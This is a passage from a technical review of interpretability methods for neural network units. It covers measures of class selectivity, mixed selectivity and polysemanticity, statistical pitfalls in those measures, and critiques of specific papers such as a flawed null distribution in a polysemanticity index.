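Gale and colleagues found the threshold with the highest informedness for each unit. The best unit, number 3290, also responds to Monarchs and has an informedness of 0.91. They report a false alarm rate above 99% for this unit and unit 1199 at their best thresholds, and of at least 96% for every unit. Their methods section defines the false alarm rate as the share of pictures outside the class that lie above the threshold, which is the false positive rate.

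The figures can't be correct under that definition. Informedness is recall minus the false positive rate, and recall can't exceed 1, so an informedness of 0.91 requires a false positive rate of at most 9%, and 0.82 requires at most 18%. A rate of 99% would leave an informedness of 0.01 or less. The reported figure must therefore be the share of above-threshold pictures that come from other classes, or 1 minus precision. Gale and colleagues explain the result this way in their text and label the plot "false alarm proportion". They also give a false alarm rate of 0.02 for the top-60 threshold, which matches 1 picture in 60, whereas the false positive rate would be 1 in 720,295.

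Even on this reading, "over 99%" is slightly too high, though nearly all of the pictures above the threshold are still not Monarchs. For unit 3290, the largest possible number of false alarms comes with a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 9%. That gives 1,241 Monarchs and about 64,800 other pictures, so 98.1% of the pictures above the threshold come from other classes. For unit 1199, recall can't exceed 94%, because 72 Monarchs are at zero, and the share from other classes is at most 98.7%.

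But much of that figure comes from how rare Monarchs are in the dataset. They make up 0.17% of the pictures, so 99.83% of the pictures above any threshold would be false alarms if the unit's activation had nothing to do with Monarchs. For a unit with a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 9%, false alarms make up 8% of the pictures above the threshold when there are two equally common classes, 45% with ten, 90% with a hundred and 98.9% with a thousand. The unit separates its class from the rest equally well in all four cases.

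An informedness of 0.91 makes the unit look good for the opposite reason, because it ignores how rare the class is. At full recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.17% for half of the pictures above the threshold to be Monarchs, which means an informedness of 0.998. So the same unit can look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on the measure. Unit 3290 would be a bad detector if used alone to find Monarchs among a thousand classes, but it could be quite valuable as one clue among thousands, since a picture above its threshold is at least 11 times as likely to be a Monarch as a random picture.

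### The Network Dissection "bus" units

Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests where in a picture a channel responds. It uses some 60,000 pictures in which every pixel is labelled with concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. It compares the pixels where the channel is strongly active with those labelled with a given concept. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach that score when just under 8% of each overlaps the other.

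Gale and colleagues studied AlexNet and two later, deeper classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. In each network, they took the channel with the highest IoU for "bus" and measured its activations for ImageNet's three bus classes.

| Network and training set | Mean for buses | Mean for other pictures | Class selectivity index | Precision in the top 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0 |
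| GoogLeNet, Places | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, Places | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

On average, the first of these channels responds three times as strongly to buses as to other pictures, but none of the 60 pictures that activate it most shows a bus. So the channel prefers buses, but something else activates it more. None of the three channels meets Zhou and colleagues' 75% criterion.

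The problem probably comes more from the low cut-off than from the IoU itself, which counts both misses and false alarms. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to Network Dissection, which scores a channel on whether it responds in the right place, because pooling discards that information.

### Features without a label, and the word "detector"

An activation that counts as a false alarm for one label may be a correct detection under another. Suppose a unit responds to orange patches with black edges. Most Monarch photographs would activate it, and so would some photographs of tigers, flowers and road signs. The unit would be a poor Monarch detector but perhaps an excellent detector of a pattern that has no ImageNet label. Gale and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about unit 1199, which they say responds to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes.

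The choice of labels also helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found so many more detectors. Their raters could write "dog" or "lamp", or name a colour or a texture. An ImageNet label may name a single breed of dog, so a unit that responds to dogs in general would get a low precision from Gale and colleagues and a high one from the raters. Letting raters use any words also has a drawback, because they can then usually find a theme in 60 pictures.

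Gale and colleagues also say that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a question of terminology. One definition they consider reasonable requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the best-informedness threshold, unit 1199 fails this definition if "more" refers to the number of pictures, because it has about a thousand hits and tens of thousands of false alarms. It passes easily if "more" refers to rates, because it responds to most Monarchs and to at most 12% of other pictures. Gale and colleagues favour a strict use of the term, and they consider 8% recall at perfect precision too low. Both sides can accept the counts, which matter more than the disagreement about the term.

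### Tests on newer networks

Researchers have since tested whole distributions of activations in other networks. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) used the AUC, the probability that a random picture of a concept activates a unit more than a random picture without it. The AUC needs no threshold and can be tested for significance. They sampled 50 units from each of four ImageNet classifiers, including a transformer, and searched for the label that best fitted each unit. Labels could be broader categories such as "truck" or combine concepts with "or", "and" and "not", so a unit did not have to match a single class.

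One unit in the network ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck". The unit is still not close to a detector, because only 150 of the 50,000 pictures in the test set belong to those three classes. An AUC of 0.96 means that about 4% of the remaining pictures, or 2,000, activate the unit more than an average picture of these vehicles does. Broader labels lowered the AUC, to 0.82 for a category that covered 1.6% of the pictures. Statistical significance doesn't help much, because with so many pictures even a weak preference can pass the test.

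Oikarinen and colleagues checked which measures can tell a correct label from a bad one. They took units with a known or well-fitting label and randomly removed half of its positive examples, then separately added enough wrong ones to double their number. A good measure should fall in both cases. Of 18 measures, only five passed, among them IoU, correlation and the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

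Precision in the top images failed because extra labels elsewhere in the dataset don't affect it. The AUC, as Bykov and colleagues use it, and a rescaled form of informedness failed when labels were missing, mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to exactly 1,000 butterfly pictures in a million. If half of them lose their label, informedness falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

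This weakness matters for mixed units. If a unit responds equally to k of C classes and to nothing else, its informedness for any one of them is 1 − (k − 1)/(C − 1), but its F1 is 2/(k + 1). With 1,000 classes, two peaks give an informedness of 0.999 and an F1 of 0.67, and ten peaks give 0.991 and 0.18. Informedness is almost as insensitive to a second peak as the class selectivity index is. F1 still depends on the threshold. For the Monarch unit, it is 0.09 at the top-60 threshold and roughly 0.03 at the best-informedness threshold, and a threshold between them might give a higher F1.

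The choice of measure changes how many selective units a study finds. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, applied four measures to a VGG-16 network that recognises both faces and objects. Up to 20% of individual units in a layer counted as face-selective if the only requirement was a response to faces at least twice as strong as to other pictures. The other three measures, which take the spread of the activations into account, found at most 3%. But when Lado and Dobs pooled each channel into one number, one of those three measures found the most, up to 35% of channels. It measures the difference between the mean responses to faces and to other pictures, relative to the spread.

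Researchers still use top images. Dravid and colleagues had a model judge each neuron's 20 top images and added a prediction task on held-out images as a check. Some evidence also suggests that the strongest activations deserve special attention. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), Goldberg, Stein and colleagues studied directions in transformer activations, each a weighted combination of many units that stands for a concept. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept had an activation above the 98th percentile of patches without it, but most pictures containing the concept had at least one such patch. In the vision-language model Llama 3.2, using the strongest patches to detect concepts in everyday photographs gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 using the average over all patches. Some of the overlap between classes in pooled activations may therefore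 come from the averaging.

Combining units can also turn weak detectors into better ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests units in sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. For the tench, a fish in a small subset of ImageNet, the F1 score rose from 0.446 with one unit to 0.768 with five. Combining units was often unnecessary in another type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. A single unit of this second type gave the best score across both types for 12 of the 15 image and text concepts. Such a unit may not reappear if the autoencoder is retrained, though. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, point out that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn substantially different features when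 only the random starting point changes.

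## What counts as a mixed-selectivity unit

A unit with two class peaks may respond to two unrelated things, or to one thing that pictures of both classes contain. Its class-wise profile can be the same in both cases, and researchers describe such units with several terms that they often conflate. In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on several independent variables, such as what an animal sees and which task it is doing. From here on, a unit in a classifier is mixed if it has two or more class peaks. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. A multifaceted unit responds to visibly different kinds of image of one concept, such as the inside and the outside of a cinema. In a comparison of methods for studying brains and artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list "Mixed selectivity / Polysemanticity" as a single topic,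 but a unit can have any of these properties without the others.

### Mixed selectivity in neuroscience

In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) require a mixed-selectivity neuron to respond consistently to at least two statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if the neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its responses to each variable, and nonlinear otherwise. Some papers, including *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, use "mixed selectivity" only for the nonlinear kind.

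For example, four invented units respond as follows to photographs of either a bus or a butterfly, in front of either a wall or leaves.

| Picture | Object unit | Background unit | Linear mixed unit | Nonlinear mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Butterfly, wall | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bus, leaves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Butterfly, leaves | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The linear unit's response is 4 for a butterfly plus 2 for leaves. No such sum fits the nonlinear unit, because leaves add 6 to its response when there is a butterfly and nothing when there is a bus. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity as an interaction. It includes as an example a grandmother cell that responds to only one combination of features, so a neuron can be both highly selective and mixed.

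Nonlinear mixing matters because it affects which pictures the next neuron can separate. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, assume a simple readout, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose the readout should respond to a butterfly on a wall and a bus among leaves, but not to the other two pictures. It can't do this if its inputs are the object unit, the background unit and the linear mixed unit. Each unit's responses to the two wanted pictures add up to the same total as its responses to the two unwanted ones (1 for the object unit, 1 for the background unit and 6 for the linear mixed unit). Whatever the weights, the readout's sums for the two pairs therefore have equal totals, so the sums for the wanted pictures can't both be above the threshold while the sums for the unwanted ones are both below it.

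If the nonlinear unit replaces the linear one, weights of 1, 1 and −1/3 give sums of 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four pictures, and a threshold of 0.5 solves the task. Each picture can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the three responses. With the linear unit, all four points lie in a plane. The nonlinear unit moves one point out of that plane, so the four form a tetrahedron and the population code gains a dimension. There are 16 ways to divide four pictures into "respond" and "don't respond". The readout can produce 14 of them with the linear unit and all 16 with the nonlinear one.

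The gap in dimension between purely selective and nonlinear mixed neurons grows quickly with the number of values each variable can take. For two variables with ten values each, purely selective neurons reach at most 19 dimensions by Fusi and colleagues' count, which includes one for the offset from zero, while nonlinear mixed neurons can reach 100. The mixed neurons reach 100 only if they are diverse, because a thousand neurons that all respond to the same combination add no more dimensions than one. When some variation is irrelevant to the task, a readout that learns from a few noisy examples of a high-dimensional response may fit the noise, and reducing the dimension can then help it generalise.

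It is less clear how common nonlinear mixing is in the brain. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which the estimated dimension reached its maximum, but only after the researchers had enlarged the recorded population by resampling. A simulated population of purely selective neurons with the same noise stayed below the maximum. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area. By contrast, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* found that activity in every cortical region it examined was close to the maximum on a measure of how many such divisions a readout can make.

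A class profile can't show mixed selectivity in the neuroscientists' sense, because the class label is a single variable. A unit that responds to buses and jellyfish has two class peaks, but it may depend only on the class. Class means also average over every other variable. If both backgrounds are equally common, the nonlinear unit in the table has a mean of 3 for butterflies and 0 for buses, which gives a class selectivity index of 1. The unit therefore looks perfectly selective for butterflies, although it doesn't respond to a butterfly on a wall.

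### Class peaks are not image-space peaks

A class peak is a class whose mean activation is clearly above the unit's baseline. An image-space peak is an image, or a group of similar images, at which the unit's response is a local maximum, so small changes to the image weaken the response. Relabelling the images can change a unit's class peaks but not its image-space peaks, which depend only on the unit and on what counts as a similar image. We can infer little about the number of one kind of peak from the number of the other, because a unit with one class peak can have one or several image-space peaks, and so can a unit with several class peaks.

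| | One image-space peak | Several image-space peaks |
|---|---|---|
| One class peak | Monarch butterflies with open wings | Grocery stores, inside and outside |
| Several class peaks | One texture, or underwater scenes | Lipstick and wild boars |

The Monarch unit is invented, and real units this simple may be rare. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) looked for different kinds of image that activate the same unit in a close relative of AlexNet. The output unit for "grocery store" responded to rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. Even the unit for bell peppers responded to red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. Each unit is multifaceted, but everything it responds to belongs to one concept.

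The grocery-store unit also shows how class peaks can spread. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues generated for it looked like rows of produce, and the network classified two of them more confidently as custard apples and figs than as a grocery store. The unit therefore probably responds to some photographs with those labels too, so its profile may have small extra peaks at those classes.

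A unit that responds to a single texture has one image-space peak, but it has a class peak for every class whose pictures often contain that texture. Units in the first two layers are extreme examples, because the simple patterns they respond to can occur in a picture of almost anything. Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeably different kinds of image for these units.

The underwater unit, in the first fully connected layer, is harder to classify. The 15 pictures that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might be the best description, but they couldn't rule out that the unit combines several distinct things. Two other methods of tracing its response to parts of the picture did not settle the question. A more direct test would be to show the network one picture of a turtle on a beach and another of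 empty water. If only the water activates the unit, the classes share one feature and the unit has one image-space peak. If the unit responds to the turtle on the beach and to a whale in an aquarium drawing that contains no blue, it has several peaks.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of units with unrelated features that Dreyer and colleagues found in the next-to-last layer of the classifier ResNet50. Unit 1929 responded to lipstick and wild boars, and unit 696 to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Unit 1506 responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with numbers, so this unit may have three class peaks but only two image-space peaks. Units like these are called polysemantic, a term that describes only their responses. One proposed cause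 is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

Some polysemantic units don't look mixed. Suppose a unit gives 10 for every Monarch and every picture with a printed watermark, and 0 for everything else. If there are 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, and 1% of the pictures in every class have a watermark, the unit's mean response is 10 for Monarchs and 0.1 for every other class, so its class selectivity index is 0.98. Yet the unit responds to 1,000 Monarchs and 9,990 watermarked pictures of other things. Its second image-space peak is larger than its first, but it is spread so thinly over the classes that it barely shows in the profile.

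The number of image-space peaks depends on how similar two images must be to belong to the same group. For example, a red pepper and a green pepper count as two peaks under a strict standard but one under a loose standard. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, usually ten, and described the true number for each unit as an open question.

### A unit for all dogs

About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Suppose a unit responds equally to all of them and to nothing else. At the level of breeds, it is mixed, with 120 class peaks and a class selectivity index of 0.79. As a detector of any one breed, it has an F1 of 0.017. Merging the breeds into a single "dog" class raises both the index and the F1 to 1 but doesn't change the unit's peaks in image space. The unit may have one such peak, if it responds to a wet black nose, or dozens, if it responds to different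 features in different breeds, such as chihuahuas and Great Danes.

Dravid and colleagues also note that a unit that responds to cats and dogs may count as having a single meaning at the level of mammals and as polysemantic at the level of species. But a broad label must still fit the unit's responses. If the unit doesn't respond to horses or whales, "mammal" is a poor description, and the unit is mixed at that level too.

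This suggests counting a unit as selective at a given level of labels if one category at that level covers its class peaks and contains few classes to which it doesn't respond. The dog unit meets this rule with the category "dog". A unit that responds to school buses and jellyfish fails it, because the narrowest ordinary category that covers both is something like "physical object", which also covers practically every other class in ImageNet. Calling a unit mixed therefore requires naming the label set, but no sensible choice of labels would make every unit selective.

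### Features that appear at medium activation

The definitions so far concern strong responses. A unit may also respond to something else at medium strength, and its top images won't show this. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training pictures, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six pictures that most activated the output unit for squares all showed large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. But of six random pictures for which the unit's activation was near zero, three showed other shapes on the left.

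Six pictures are too few to measure the effect of position. O'Mahony and colleagues then found stronger evidence using larger datasets of faces and birds. They retrained classifiers on pictures with intermediate activations, and accuracy improved for groups of pictures that don't fit a misleading pattern in the training data.

The square unit's activation appears to depend on both shape and position, so it shows mixed selectivity in the neuroscientists' sense, but it isn't mixed in the sense of having several class peaks. It has only one image-space peak. A heart on the left lies on the slope of that peak, since turning it into a square would raise the activation further. A unit that responded strongly to lipstick and half as strongly to wild boars could have two image-space peaks. The boars would form the second, lower peak if making a boar more boar-like raised the response and making it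 less so lowered it.

Network Dissection normally uses only the highest 0.5% of a channel's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead divided all activations above zero into ranges and searched for the combination of concepts that best matched each one. The labels varied with the range. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which presents the same method, labels for the lowest range were often generic, such as "sky or blue", and most units shared the same few. Such weak responses are poor evidence that a particular unit is mixed. But the network's predictions depended about as much on the other ranges as on the highest one, so not everything below the highest range is noise.

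Language models have a similar pattern. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) recorded neurons while models processed labelled texts, such as news articles about sport or business. In the neurons with the strongest responses, each topic had its own bell-shaped range of activations, and these ranges overlapped only a little. The ranges overlapped much more in other neurons. When the researchers tried to erase one topic by changing a neuron only within that topic's range, they did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than by switching the neuron off. A neuron like this has a graded profile similar to unit C's, so whether it counts as mixed depends on the researcher's threshold.

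### Neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire at a moderate rate even when an animal looks at a blank grey screen, so their activity can fall as well as rise. In macaques, many of these neurons are excited by one kind of image and suppressed by another. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether words could describe both kinds. They studied 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate area. An animal could not view all 1.2 million photographs, so they used a digital twin, a network trained to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they selected the 15 photographs predicted to excite it most and the 15 predicted to suppress it most. A language model then described what each set had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the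 descriptions.

In V4, the pictures made from the exciting descriptions drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and the pictures made from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random photographs reached the 95th percentile for only about 10% of neurons. These responses are all predictions from the digital twin, and no animal saw the new pictures. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the suppression is just a response to a general lack of interesting content in the picture.

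Such a neuron carries information about two features, but it isn't mixed in the sense of having several class peaks, because it has only one peak and one trough. Whether it is polysemantic depends on whether "responds to" includes responding with less activity. The two features could also arguably be counted as one, because the activity changes gradually between them, as a thermometer's reading does between cold and hot.

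The trough barely affects scores for class preference. If a neuron's mean response is 10 for one class, 0 for another and 5 for the other eight, its class selectivity index is 0.38. If the suppressed class also had a mean of 5, the index would be 0.33. In an artificial network, a ReLU can also hide a trough completely if the unit's values for most other pictures are already negative.

### Who decides that two features are unrelated

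The definition of a polysemantic unit depends on how we decide which classes are "unrelated". One option is to use WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges words from general to specific, so the distance between two classes in it can measure how related they are. This gives the same answer every time, but WordNet groups things by what they are rather than what they look like. A zebra and a striped awning are far apart in WordNet, so a unit that responds to stripes would count as polysemantic even though a single feature explains its responses.

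A model that handles both images and text can judge a neuron's top images by their appearance. Dravid and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to accept any shared visual feature, including stripes, curved edges and glossy surfaces, even if the objects differed. A different instruction would presumably have given different results. Almost any neuron can seem to have a single feature when the model sees only two images, and the share of neurons that it judged to have one fell as Dravid and colleagues raised the number of top images from 2 to 50, though it began to level off at around 20.

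As a check, the model predicted which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the model detected something real in the top images, but it is weaker evidence that the model counted the features correctly. A model could predict a neuron's responses perfectly whether it described the neuron as responding to "lipstick or wild boars" or found a single feature common to both. The test was also fairly easy, because half of the new pictures came from just below the top 20 and the other half from the bottom 50% of activations.

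People are unreliable judges of whether a unit's top examples share a feature, partly because they find patterns too readily. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random combinations of units showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. People can also miss a feature for which they have no word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct piece of information that recurs in different contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. For example, hedge mazes and toy terriers may share a tufted texture that a network can use but people don't normally name. The same limit may explain why, in Lad and colleagues' work on V1, pictures made from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for only 56% of neurons.

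New pictures can test a claim that two features are related. If tufted texture explains unit 696, the unit should respond to a tufted carpet but not to a hedge maze seen from so high up that the leaves blur together. If it responds to the distant maze but not the carpet, it probably responds to mazes and terriers separately. The test can't prove that no common feature exists, because another proposed feature might explain both responses. Calling a unit "polysemantic" is therefore always provisional, though one good set of pictures can be enough to show that a unit's class peaks share a feature.

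## How units are sorted into types, and how the sorting is checked

To sort units by their class profiles, a researcher has to decide how high a class mean must be to count as a peak, and when several peaks count as one thing. Neither decision has a standard answer, but a full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the label set and the pooling method, and compute the profile from pictures that the network did not see in training.
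2. Estimate the unit's baseline, for example as the median of its class means, and subtract it from every entry.
3. Count a class as a peak if what remains of its mean is at least a set fraction, such as half, of the highest.
4. If there are several peaks, look for a category that covers them and contains few other classes.
5. Call the unit selective if it has one peak or if step 4 finds such a category, mixed if it has several peaks and no such category, and unselective if it has no peaks or if most classes are peaks.

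The number of peaks a unit has depends on the threshold. If we ignore the baseline for now and set the threshold at half of the highest mean, unit A has one peak, unit B has two, unit C has six and unit D has ten.

| Threshold (share of the highest mean) | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 75% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
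| 10% | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Unit B has two peaks at every threshold, because none of its class means lies between 0 and 10. If the two classes are school bus and jellyfish, it is mixed whatever threshold the researcher chooses. Unit C has no such gap, so its type depends on the threshold. It is selective at 95%, mixed at 75% and unselective at 10%. If "most classes" means more than half, unit C is unselective at 50%, where it has six peaks, and mixed at 60%, where it has five.

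Subtracting the median leaves units A and B unchanged but cuts unit C from six peaks to three. Unit D loses all its peaks and stays unselective. The subtraction matters most for a unit with a high baseline. If one class has a mean of 10 and the other nine have 6, all ten classes pass the half-of-maximum threshold before the subtraction, but only one passes after it. Graded profiles are sensitive to these choices, so it is better to report the number of peaks at several thresholds than at one.

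### The highest of many noisy means

The class means, treated as exact so far, are in practice averages over a limited number of pictures. Some therefore come out too high by chance, and the selectivity index uses the highest one.

A unit with no class preference might have activations with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 classes. With 50 pictures per class, its class means would scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the centre, so the top class mean would be about 1.46. The index would then be 0.46/2.46, or about 0.19, although the true value is 0.

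The error is larger for units that are usually inactive. If a unit gives 10 for a random tenth of all pictures and 0 for the rest, its mean is still 1, but its standard deviation is 3. On average, five of a class's 50 pictures activate the unit, but in the class with the most, out of 1,000, about 13 typically do so by chance. That class has a mean of 2.6, so the unit's index is 0.44, which is higher than the 0.33 for unit C, whose preference is real.

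ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures in each of its 1,000 classes, so this case is realistic. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) computed the index over the ImageNet classes for the channels of ResNet-50 at every epoch of training. Comparing epochs requires estimating the chance level at each one, because that level rises if activations become sparser during training, even if no channel comes to prefer a class. The problem is much smaller with few classes and many pictures per class. For the first unit above, CIFAR-10's test set, which has ten classes of 1,000 pictures each, would give an index of about 0.03.

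The problem recurs when the index is computed on small training batches. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) used the index in its training objective and computed it on each batch, but used the whole test set for its analyses. With ten classes and 13 pictures of each in a batch, the same unit would score about 0.20, so values from a batch and from the test set are not comparable.

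One remedy is to split the pictures of each class into two halves, choose the top class on the first half and compute the index on the second. A class that came top in the first half by chance has no advantage in the second, so a unit with no preference scores 0 on average. Individual scores still vary, by about 0.1 in the example with 50 pictures per class, and some are negative. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results reduces the variation somewhat.

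The other remedy is to shuffle the labels among the pictures, recompute the index, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The results show which scores the unit would get if its activations had nothing to do with the classes. They take account of how sparse the unit is, because the activations stay the same. If only 1% of the shuffled scores reach the unit's real score, chance is a poor explanation for that score. The cut-off has to be stricter for a whole layer, because among 2,048 channels with no class preference, about 100 would exceed the 95th percentile of their own shuffled scores.

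Shuffling tests whether a unit has any preference, but not how strong the preference is or how many classes share it. With enough pictures, even a tiny preference passes. The test is still worth running before counting peaks, because the five-step procedure can mistake pure noise for a mixed unit. In the example with 1,000 classes, subtracting the median leaves only chance differences, and about 53 classes reach half of the highest one, so the procedure would count them all as peaks and call the unit mixed. Requiring a class to pass the threshold in both halves of the data cuts the false peaks to about three.

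### Groups among the top images

Many methods sort units by their top images instead of their profiles. These methods don't require a full set of class labels, but they still require cut-offs. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, sorted the 352,256 neurons of LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes pictures and text. For each neuron they collected the 50 samples with the highest activations. A sample counted as visual if more than four image patches had an activation above 2, as text if more than two pieces of text had an activation above 3, as multi-modal if both were true and as unknown if neither was. They then recorded the proportion of each neuron's samples in each of the four categories, which preserves more information than a single type. A multi-modal neuron need not be polysemantic. For example, one responded to doughnuts in the picture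 and to the word for them.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, ask whether a channel's top images fall into separate groups. They take the 50 image patches that activate the channel most and use CLIP's image encoder to turn each into a list of 512 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The K-means algorithm then divides the patches into two to five clusters. The Polysemanticity Index combines three scores for the resulting clusters.

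The first, S, measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, let a be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is

(b − a) / the larger of a and b.

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the silhouette is 0.6. S is the average silhouette over all 50 patches, using the number of clusters that gives the highest average.

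The second score, Q, measures how well the clusters match the class labels. It is twice the mutual information between cluster and label, divided by the sum of their entropies, and runs from 0 to 1. The third, D, measures how easy the clusters are to name. CLIP can also compare pictures with text, so Gupta and Kumar compare the average of each cluster with 1,602 short phrases (267 class names and general concepts, each worded six ways). D is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best phrase, averaged over the clusters.

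Gupta and Kumar then compare each score with a null distribution, the values it would take by chance. They generate 20 such values per score, subtract the mean of these values from the real score and divide by their standard deviation. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the result z into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a score at chance level. The index is the product of the three numbers, so a channel at chance on all three scores gets 0.125.

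They applied the index to the last two groups of layers in ResNet-50, using pictures from the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. A random channel had a higher index than a random null sample 98.7% of the time in the final group and 94.0% of the time in the group before it. (The text once gives 59.9% for the final group, but the results table and the introduction both give 98.7%.) The final group's median index was above the earlier group's 75th percentile. Channel 1680 had a high index, with 54% of its top patches showing column-like structures and 46% showing foliage or similar textures. Channel 1721, which responded to dog faces, had a lower index.

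### A null that changes nothing

The null for S cannot test how well separated a channel's clusters are. Gupta and Kumar randomly rotate all 50 lists of numbers together, and they note that rotations preserve distances. The silhouette depends only on distances, so every rotated copy has the same best clustering and the same S as the original. The mean of the null distribution therefore equals the real score, so z is 0 and the calibrated S is 0.5 for every channel.

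If so, the index is half the product of the other two calibrated scores, so it can't exceed 0.5 and the clustering score doesn't affect how the channels rank. K-means starts from random positions and may find slightly different clusters each time, but this would only add noise.

The published results don't match what this null should produce. In the final group of layers, S alone separated real channels from null samples perfectly (100%), whereas rotation should give about 50%. The code may have done something else, such as rotating each patch's list separately. That would destroy the clusters, but it would also make the test far too easy, because random lists of 512 numbers are nearly all equally far apart. Almost any real photographs, even 50 drawn at random, would form better clusters. A more informative null would draw 50 points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same centre and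 spread as the real patches. A channel would then have to show more separation than K-means produces by cutting one elongated group in two.

The other two scores also have weaknesses. CLIP gives photographs of the same class similar embeddings, so clusters tend to match labels for any varied set of pictures, whether or not one channel selected them. D doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both match "dog" can score as high as a cluster of dogs and a cluster of cars. Unless the six wordings of each concept are merged first, the gap may be between two wordings of "dog".

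The rankings are also unstable. Gupta and Kumar's channel rankings from 40 and 50 patches had a correlation of only 0.42. Changing the text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for D.

Their experiment with swapped patches gives more direct evidence, though for only ten high-scoring channels. When they replaced the patch that most activated a channel with another from the same cluster, the activation rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. A patch from an unrelated channel lowered it, which supports the idea that each cluster contains something the channel responds to. But a patch from the channel's other cluster also lowered it. If the channel responds strongly to both clusters, that patch should have activated it about as much as one from the same cluster, unless it didn't fit the surrounding picture.

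Simpler clustering measures don't use a null, so they avoid the faulty one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) always divides a unit's top examples into two clusters and subtracts the similarity of the clusters' average directions from 1. Even a unit with one feature therefore scores above zero, and only a comparison with other units shows whether its score is high. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) chooses the number of clusters from the data and groups responses by what caused them instead of how the images look. For each strong response, it multiplies every activation in the previous layer by its weight to get that layer's exact contributions, then groups responses that the same earlier units produced. This could separate two features with similar CLIP embeddings, or group a hedge maze with a toy terrier if both excite the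 unit through the same texture.

### Labels for the whole range of activations

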